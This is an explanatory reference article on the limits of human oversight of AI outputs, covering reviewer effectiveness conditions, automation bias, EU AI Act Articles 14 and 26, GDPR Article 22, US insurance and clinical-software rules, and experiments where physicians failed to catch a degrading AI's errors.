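# Limits of human supervision as a control on AI in sectors that depend on its outputs

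## What human supervision of AI is meant to do and what it requires

Human supervision of AI means that a person monitors or reviews an AI system's outputs and has the power to change or stop them. Statutes usually call it human oversight, while engineers often speak of a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces that phrase to several origins, including aviation, where the human had to prevent unintended harm, and the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human had to authorise consequential actions. Many laws and professional rules now rely on such a person as the safeguard against wrong AI outputs.

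*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology department that uses an AI tool on CT scans of the head. The tool looks for acute bleeding, marks suspect regions, attaches a probability score and moves worrying scans up the worklist. A radiologist then reads the images, accepts or changes the finding, and signs the report. If the tool misses a bleed and the radiologist signs anyway, the referral to a neurosurgeon may come too late. A false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment.

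The radiologist here is the reviewer, the professional who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the company that developed the tool is the provider. An override occurs when the radiologist rejects or changes the tool's finding. Deference occurs when the radiologist signs the report without judging the scan independently, whether because of trust, fatigue or a long queue, and the finished report looks the same as one signed after a careful review.

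Supervision is effective control only if it stops or corrects wrong outputs. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly distinguishes involvement that tangibly affects outcomes from involvement that is a formality or a gesture.

### Approving, monitoring and auditing

Where a review falls in the process determines what the reviewer can still prevent. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test based on what happens if the human does nothing.

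If a report cannot leave the department until a radiologist signs it, the radiologist's task is to approve each output. If an AI tool reorders the worklist by itself and a radiologist may move a scan back up, the task is to monitor a process that continues without their approval, which is also called being "on the loop". An older scale of automation puts these arrangements at adjacent levels. At one, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that moving between these levels changes the kind of role the human has, not just the amount of authority.

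Auditing happens after decisions have taken effect. A senior radiologist goes through last month's reports, or a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. Either may get the tool retrained or restricted, but neither can help the patient whose bleed went unreported. A delay alone does not make a review an audit. If a batch of decisions waits three days for a reviewer before release, the reviewer can still stop each one.

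Each form of supervision has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval as the strongest and slowest form, which degrades into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades, and review of aggregate performance scales well but reveals harm to individuals late. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, concedes in its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) that some systems decide too fast and too often for anyone to monitor each case, and suggests that organisations analyse samples instead. The resolution also warns that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if recourse comes only after a person has felt the effects. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because sampling may improve later decisions but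 does little for people already affected by errors.

A compulsory signature does not guarantee supervision either, because a person can click "approve" on every case without exercising judgement. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared monitor who is able to step in may protect people better. They also note that the radiologist both uses the tool to do the work and has to catch its mistakes, which can reduce the radiologist's critical distance. Where a deployer cannot avoid this double role, they recommend adding an independent layer of supervision above it.

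### What supervision is for

The usual case for supervision combines several reasons. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, list practical, ethical and legal ones: people can detect faulty or discriminatory outputs and take over when a system fails, someone remains accountable, and the EU AI Act requires supervision of high-risk systems, the category with its strictest duties. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine possible roles for the human, some of which have little to do with accuracy, such as slowing a process down, giving reasons to those affected, or preserving a job.

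The most familiar aim of human supervision is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS that, without human involvement, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unmonitored, and began to garnish wages and tax refunds when no answer came. A later audit found an error rate of 93% in these automated cases. Among cases with a human reviewer, 44% of the fraud allegations were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably measure what the reviewers added, and even if they account for all of it, they still let many false accusations through.

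Another aim of supervision is to account for individual circumstances, because an output can be sound for most people and wrong for one of them. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate does not hold for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a physician who knows about the refusal can adjust it. If reviewers make such adjustments by default, the deployer loses consistency in how it treats similar cases.

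Human supervision is also meant to provide accountability, so that somebody answers for the decision. This is fair when the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to decide. Without them, the reviewer becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame and shields the system and the people who designed or bought it. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. The ship had a new, error-prone navigation system whose display showed in very small type which station controlled the steering. The Navy later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

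A deployer can therefore have someone to blame for errors without having anyone who catches them. Supervision works as a safeguard only if reviewers stop wrong outputs, including those that are wrong only for the person concerned.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that supervision exists mainly to reduce risk. They identify four conditions that are all necessary for a person to do that.

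*Causal power* means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking. Watching alone does not count, nor do "pseudo-options" such as a broken stop button. In medicine, *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) requires that if a physician disputes a diagnosis, the corrected result takes effect. In 2020, Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that it had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

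*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would do. A radiologist, for example, needs to know anatomy and also that the tool performs worse when the patient has moved during the scan. Boeing 737 MAX pilots had a serious gap in this knowledge because their training materials lacked adequate information about an automated flight-control system that could push the nose down. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people.

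*Self-control* means the reviewer can decide on a course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep or the job itself can take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

*Fitting intentions* means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests. The extreme failure is ill will, and a more ordinary one is a conflict of duties, as when a hiring manager has to both guard against unfair rankings and invite only the candidates who look best. Reviewers also need motivation. Faas and colleagues point out that experts who used to do a task themselves may find supervising it monotonous and far from what they are good at.

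Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. In this conceptual scheme, effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough in a given setting. The scheme is most useful for identifying which condition is missing. For example, a hospital can buy better displays and train its radiologists thoroughly, but still give them strong reasons to sign off quickly.

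Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as a stop button that halts an entire production line. This distinction matters a great deal where organisations rely heavily on AI. Radiologists may have a real option to switch off an AI tool, but hardly any would use it if their department could not get through the night's scans without the tool. Gaube and colleagues treat unattractive options separately under feasibility, which covers the effort and cost of an intervention and the harm it might itself do.

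### Automation bias and dependence

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition of it as using automated results "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A reviewer may follow wrong advice, as when a radiologist reports a bleed that isn't there because the tool marked one, or may miss what the system missed, as when a radiologist overlooks a bleed after only glancing at an unmarked scan. The habit is partly reasonable, because when a system is nearly always right, it makes sense to spend one's attention elsewhere. A long spell without bad consequences encourages people to check even less.

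Deference is a broader term than automation bias, because a reviewer can also defer knowingly. The EDPS describes operators who let an output stand because they fear the consequences of overriding one that later proves correct. Teaching them about automation bias would not address this fear.

An organisation or sector is dependent on AI when it cannot cut its use of AI without serious loss of service, money or safety. Dependence in this sense describes the organisation, not the reviewer's state of mind. An organisation protects itself by keeping a fallback, meaning the staff, skills, time and systems to continue the work without AI. Heavy use alone does not amount to dependence. A hospital that runs an AI tool on every head CT can still switch it off if it employs enough radiologists to read all the scans unaided, but not if it has let those posts lapse.

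*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), an analysis of policing, suggests why a deployer might let the fallback go. It argues that with a narrow tool, the human only has to judge whether an output makes sense in a wider context, whereas general-purpose AI automates the analysis itself, so supervising it properly takes the time, attention and expertise that adoption was supposed to free up. The paper calls it incoherent to expect both the full savings and the full scrutiny. That seems too strong for tasks where checking an answer takes far less work than producing it, such as confirming that a quoted document exists. It fits much better for a summary of a thousand pages of evidence, where finding an omission may mean reading them all. If the police force has already given those hours to other work, it has lost both the check and the fallback.

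### A simple model of effective control

The following model is this reference's own illustration and not a result from the literature. Suppose that an AI output is wrong. The chance that supervision stops it is

**d × w × a**

where

- *d* is the chance that the reviewer notices the error;
- *w* is the chance that a reviewer who notices it objects;
- *a* is the chance that, once the reviewer objects, a workable alternative exists, meaning another way to get the work done in time and at a bearable cost.

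Each factor after the first is conditional on the step before it, so the three can be multiplied even if they are not independent. Epistemic access and sustained attention raise *d*, fitting intentions and the self-control to act on them raise *w*, and causal power and feasibility raise *a*.

If, to use hypothetical values, reviewers notice 60% of wrong outputs (*d* = 0.6), object to 70% of those they notice (*w* = 0.7) and stop 50% of those they object to (*a* = 0.5), they stop 21% of wrong outputs (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21). Out of 100 wrong outputs, they notice 60, object to 42 and stop 21, and the other 79 take effect.

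The formula leaves out needless overrides, which can outweigh the gains. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. At a rate of 0.21, reviewers stop about 10 of the 50. If they also overturn 2% of the 950 correct outputs, they lose 19 good results. The formula also gives trivial and fatal errors the same weight, and it assumes that whatever replaces a rejected output is better. It doesn't show how the factors affect one another either. Reviewers who learn that their objections have no effect may well stop objecting and eventually stop checking the outputs.

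The value of *a* also depends on what the reviewer objects to. A radiologist who spots one bleed the tool missed can usually write the correct finding, so *a* is close to 1. If the radiologist objects to the tool itself because it has begun to miss bleeds regularly, every scan on the worklist has to be handled another way, and *a* may be close to 0.

Because the factors multiply, the result can never exceed the smallest of them, and a sector can score high on one factor and still lack effective control. For example, a benefits agency might have caseworkers who notice 95% of wrong outputs and object to 90% of those, but so few people to decide cases by hand that only one objection in ten changes the decision. It would stop fewer than 9% of its wrong outputs, and training the caseworkers to notice every error would raise that figure only to 9%. An insurer with the same readiness to object and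 plenty of staff to take cases back (*a* = 0.95), but whose reviewers notice only a fifth of the errors, would stop about 17%. Better training could be worth paying for at the insurer, but the agency would help its claimants more by hiring people who can decide cases without the AI.

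## What the law assumes about the person who reviews AI output

Laws rely on human reviewers in two ways. The EU AI Act requires whoever develops or uses a high-risk system to make it possible for people to supervise it. Other laws treat human review as a reason for lighter rules. EU data protection law, for example, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and US law exempts some medical software from regulation if a clinician can check the basis of its advice. Under both approaches, the protection depends on a reviewer whose working conditions legislators do not control.

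### The five abilities in Article 14

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because it is a regulated product, as many medical devices are, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, scoring people's credit or assessing claims for public benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

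Article 14, the Act's main rule on supervision, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Providers can build supervision measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

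The fourth paragraph of the article lists what reviewers must be able to do. Take a benefits office where an AI system assesses claims and a caseworker reviews the assessments. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the caseworker can:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. The caseworker might need to know that it handles irregular earnings badly, and to notice if it suddenly refuses twice as many claims as last month;
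- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for a decision that a person will take;
- (c) interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.7 could mean a 70% chance that the claimant is ineligible, or only that the claim looks riskier than 70% of the others;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
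- (e) intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five abilities. Abilities (a) to (c) help a reviewer notice an error, while (d) and (e) let the reviewer act on it. The safe state in (e) is a state of the system, so a claims system can halt in a safe state even if thousands of people are left waiting for their money.

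A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is the only case in which the article sets a number of reviewers or requires them to judge separately. The rule does not apply to police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

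### What deployers must provide

Under Article 26, deployers must assign supervision to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendments to the Act left this sentence unchanged. The article does not define "necessary", and deployers may organise their own resources when carrying out the measures the provider has specified. The benefits office could therefore decide how many claims each caseworker reviews in a day.

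Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Banks and insurers count as meeting the monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules of financial services law. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.

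The duty to suspend is the strongest requirement in either article. It rests on the assumption that the deployer can manage without the system, but neither article requires a deployer to keep a fallback. An office that no longer employs enough caseworkers to assess claims without it would have to choose between breaching the duty and leaving claimants unpaid.

The EU has relaxed a related duty on staff knowledge. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that providers and deployers previously had to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, which lowers their legal risk if an individual employee falls short. Article 26 still requires competent reviewers for high-risk systems.

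### When the duties apply

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. White & Case report that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with an Annex III use and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The benefits office has until December 2027 to comply, and a hospital with an AI tool that counts as a high-risk medical device has until August 2028.

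The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. So providers have no harmonised standard that specifies what the five abilities require in practice.

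Official guidance is incomplete too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May, cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for such systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte found no formal timetable for adoption (*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, 2026). Even the final version will not be binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

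### Reserving insurance denials for clinicians

Some US states have already imposed a narrower duty on health insurers. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issue must make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

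These laws are more specific than Article 14 about who decides and what that person must consider. They protect patients selectively, since an insurer may let software approve a claim without a clinician. Neither law sets a minimum time for a review. A medical director who signs hundreds of denials a day may be breaking the Arizona law, but a regulator would have to show that the director's judgement was not independent, which is very hard to tell from a signature.

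### Decisions that are not "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that legislation authorises with safeguards. Because of the word "solely", it does not apply when a human reviewer takes a real part in the decision.

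Many countries have copied this approach. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and found that 20 of them restricted solely automated decisions. Green objects that, read literally, such rules let an organisation avoid the restriction by adding any nominal human step, so they may encourage the rubber-stamping they were meant to prevent. Many of these laws also let people ask for human review after a decision. This puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to request a review.

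According to Green, a working party of EU data protection authorities insisted that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the UK regulator warned that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22.

The Court of Justice went further in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, rejecting the agency's view that the lender had made the decision and the agency had only supplied information. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision is automated if the automated result was decisive for the outcome, even if the person responsible had both the formal and the substantive power to decide otherwise.

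They conclude that a deployer could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. If caseworkers at the benefits office have all five abilities but nearly always follow the score, the office may satisfy the AI Act but not the GDPR. The judgment reduces the legal value of a nominal reviewer, but it is hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a given decision.

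In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision about each suspect, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS argues that where people rely this heavily on recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding by itself and set up supervision accordingly. This practical rule fits the judgment, though the EDPS says it does not intend to interpret the law.

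The GDPR may change. In July 2026, White & Case reported that the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating amendments to it, which were proposed in the same package as the AI Omnibus.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. Under its main data protection provisions, which came into force in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also allows solely automated decisions more widely, as long as the organisation informs people and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The test therefore now often determines whether a person gets these safeguards, rather than whether the decision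 is allowed.

Requiring "meaningful" review improves on a test that any signature could pass. Green found the word in seven of the 41 policies and complained that none of them defined it. The UK act names a factor to consider but sets no threshold, although ministers can specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful.

### Software whose basis a clinician can review

The US exemption for clinical software relies on the reviewer even more directly. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge, and its purpose must be to support or advise a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily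 on them. A program that suggests a drug after comparing a patient's record with treatment guidelines may qualify, but a tool that analyses head CT scans does not.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, widened the exemption in practice in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the revised guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

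The exemption depends on what the software allows a professional to do, and a manufacturer does not have to show that busy doctors read the basis for a recommendation before they follow it. A single recommendation gives doctors less to compare than a list of options, so the revised guidance relies more on a review that nobody measures.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, human involvement does not affect whether an Annex III system is high-risk, because it cannot change the system's intended purpose. A provider cannot remove a benefits-assessment system from the high-risk category by requiring a caseworker to approve each result. The law requires human supervision of high-risk systems, so that supervision cannot also exempt a system from the classification.

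The draft still leaves the reviewer a smaller role. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts an Annex III system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work a person has already completed, or detects departures from earlier decision patterns. The last exemption applies only if the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review that covers both what the original assessor considered and the system's result. Systems that profile people cannot use any of these exemptions.

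The Commission does not count a recommendation on an individual case as preparatory under Article 6(3), because it considers that a specific recommendation plays a decisive role even when a person makes the decision. Under the US exemption, software can give the same kind of recommendation and remain unregulated because a professional makes the decision. The comparison is inexact, since medical software in the EU usually becomes high-risk through product safety law, to which Article 6(3) does not apply, but the two regimes treat the human's final decision in opposite ways.

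Before the draft appeared, Laux and Ruschemeier saw a gap in Article 6(3). Before putting a system on the market, providers assess for themselves whether an exemption applies, with no prior check by an authority. A system intended only to support a human decision may still influence it through automation bias, but Article 14 no longer applies once the provider has declared the system exempt. The draft's definition of proper review narrows this gap in theory, but the provider still has to predict how reviewers in another organisation will behave.

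### Competence, time, authority and motive

These laws assume a reviewer who is competent, has enough time, can overrule the system and wants to get the decision right. Article 26 names competence and authority, but time is at best part of "necessary support", and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions motive. In 2025 the EDPS listed flawed assumptions about supervision, and its examples show how each of these four can fail.

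On competence, the EDPS cites a tool that police and judges in the Basque Country use to estimate the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. Many of them reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed the scores uncritically. Articles 14 and 26 would address that failure if they applied to the tool. Green raises a problem that training may not solve. Organisations often adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, and judging a prediction can be harder than making one. This objection is strongest where the reviewer and the system work from the same data. A caseworker who knows something the system doesn't, such as that a claimant has just left hospital, can correct its assessment even if the system usually predicts better.

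Legislators also expect explanations to help reviewers. Article 14 requires that reviewers can interpret outputs, and the US exemption covers software whose basis they can review. But an explanation doesn't guarantee that a professional will notice when an output is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

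Poland's public employment service gave reviewers too little time and, in some offices, too little authority. From 2014 to 2019 it used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. If an employer did the same with a high-risk system under the AI Act, the ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to give reviewers authority. The workload would be harder to challenge because the Act does not specify how much time is enough.

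The most serious omission from Article 14's list of abilities is motive. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data to identify overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system. They could have had all five of the abilities in Article 14 and still issued the same unjust debts.

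The EDPS also reports a study by the European Commission's research centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer who wants good supervision can change this behaviour, but a legal requirement to appoint capable people probably won't.

The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failures, so they cannot show how often supervision fails.

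### Supervision as an excuse for a poor system

Green argues that the 41 policies expect people to do checking that most research suggests they cannot do. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a reviewer makes it acceptable to use systems that would otherwise face more resistance, and shifts the blame to front-line staff when those systems fail.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The case concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only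 by changing some sentences, so it has no use if it may only accompany a sentence the judge would have passed anyway.

The argument undermines the court's reason for upholding that particular sentence. It is less effective against discretion in general, since a score can be one of several considerations and change the outcome of a few close cases without deciding any case on its own. Green would reply that people who try to weigh a score this way often give it more influence than they realise.

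Green concludes more broadly that if officials do not trust a system without frequent human corrections, they should improve it or stop using it. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The EDPS makes a similar point about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers had relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system needed to challenge it.

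Even a good system makes some mistakes, though, and a reviewer may reduce the resulting harm, so Green's criticism applies more strongly where review replaces other rules than where it adds to them. The US software exemption lifts other rules when a human is present, so a failed review can leave no other protection. Article 14 adds supervision to requirements on accuracy, data and documentation that apply anyway, so those protections remain even if the reviewer does poorly. An agency may still buy a weak system, believing that its staff will catch the errors. Green would therefore require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it.

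### Who has to counter automation bias

The AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this allocation of responsibility does not match the causes of the bias. Research links it to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability, the social environment and how a system presents information. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the other factors. For example, a provider could put a warning on a caseworker's screen but have no say in how many claims the caseworker must review that day.

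Laux and Ruschemeier suggest closing the gap through interpretation. Article 26 requires "necessary" competence, training and support. They think it plausible to read this requirement together with Article 14, so that deployers must also counter the bias as far as they control its causes. Otherwise, they see a risk that providers will treat the duty as only a duty to give notice.

A provider might also overcorrect by designing prompts that make reviewers constantly doubt the system. The deployer and the people affected would then suffer the consequences of needless overrides. The Act names only automation bias, which may reflect a preference for reviewers who wrongly reject an output over those who wrongly accept one. Its legislative history contains no explanation for the choice.

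Enforcement would be difficult under either reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves bias, since psychologists normally need many data points to establish it. Re-running a review process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamps on decisions. If caseworkers at the benefits office approved most refusals within five seconds, an expert could draw conclusions from the time stamps without knowing what any caseworker was thinking.

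Sometimes there is no agreed right answer against which to judge the reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example of a hiring system whose provider treats it as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%. The women's rate is therefore only 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test, although interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who lets the list stand may have deferred to the system or may have sensibly judged that a gap of one person is too small to prove unfairness. EU discrimination law, which depends more on context than on fixed ratios, might support either conclusion.

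### Capability as the legal standard

Defenders of the AI Act can answer many of these criticisms from its text. Article 14 requires that people can *effectively* oversee a system, and its fourth paragraph lists what they must be able to do. A person who merely sits beside the system, or signs whatever it produces because there is no practical alternative, does not meet that description. Laux and Ruschemeier also rely on the word "effectively" to argue that providers must do more than supply information, because a duty of effective supervision would mean little if nobody had to check whether the measures worked.

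This is a good reply to the charge that the Act requires only a human presence. It covers the Basque officials who could not interpret a risk score and, through Article 26, the Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides. It doesn't cover Robodebt, because a capability standard is met when people are able to object, even if they never do. In the model *d × w × a*, the two articles can raise the chance that a reviewer notices an error and secure the power to reject an individual output. They do little to raise *w*, the willingness to object. The duty to suspend a dangerous system assumes that a workable alternative exists but does nothing to create one.

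How demanding the standard is will depend on how deployers and providers have to prove they meet it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that it would be best to test each supervision arrangement empirically for automation bias, for example by measuring whether the office's caseworkers catch wrong assessments under their normal workload. They doubt that legislators or standards bodies will require such costly testing for every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they propose a checklist of the bias's known causes and remedies, which psychologists would verify against current research.

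## How often reviewers catch AI errors, and whether their changes help

Researchers can test whether people catch an AI's errors by showing them deliberately wrong outputs and counting how many they reject. They also need to count the correct outputs that people reject, because someone who rejected every output would catch every error. Many experiments report only the accuracy of the final decisions, so readers have to work out these two counts from the experiment's design.

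### Physicians supervising an AI that gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports one of the most direct tests. The 48 participants, who were 11 experienced doctors, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system.

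The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers by hand so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings. It was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In that last block, the picture on the screen and the sound also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that something had broken.

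Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they classified a recording. The other half first had to give their own classification and say how confident they were, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think a case through before the AI can influence them.

Final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so participants rejected 58% of its errors and accepted 42%. Tossing a coin would have rejected half. Harder recordings do not explain the decline, because unassisted accuracy in the group that judged first stayed about the same throughout. From the second block onwards, participants did worse with the AI than that group did without it.

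In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, and the same participants who intervened too little when it performed badly now intervened too much. They would have scored higher by accepting every answer. The totals imply that they overturned between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many participants caught its single error.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the reverse. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the gap in that one block could be chance, so it does not establish that judging first does harm. Participants who judged first formed an independent opinion but then gave it up. Their confidence in their own first judgement fell faster than their trust in the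 AI, even though their judgement had not got worse. The researchers suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the malfunctioning system had got worse, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. The AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system is of little use if reviewers are the only source of warning and fail to notice the problem.

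The experiment differed from clinical practice. Participants had no patient to examine and no clinical information beyond the recording, and a real malfunction would rarely progress from 10% errors to 100% within 40 cases. The researchers expect supervision to be harder in a busy clinic, though it might be easier in one respect, because a doctor who can examine the patient has more evidence for detecting a wrong output.

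### Earlier studies and language models

The failure rate is close to those in much older studies. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. In a 2003 study of electrocardiograms, physicians were more accurate with correct advice than without any, but far less accurate when the advice was wrong. The tasks differ too much to show a trend, but the results don't suggest that the problem is limited to one generation of software.

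Two experiments from 2023 found the same weakness with newer imaging tools. In the first, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the second, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI. This figure does not measure how many of the AI's errors they caught.

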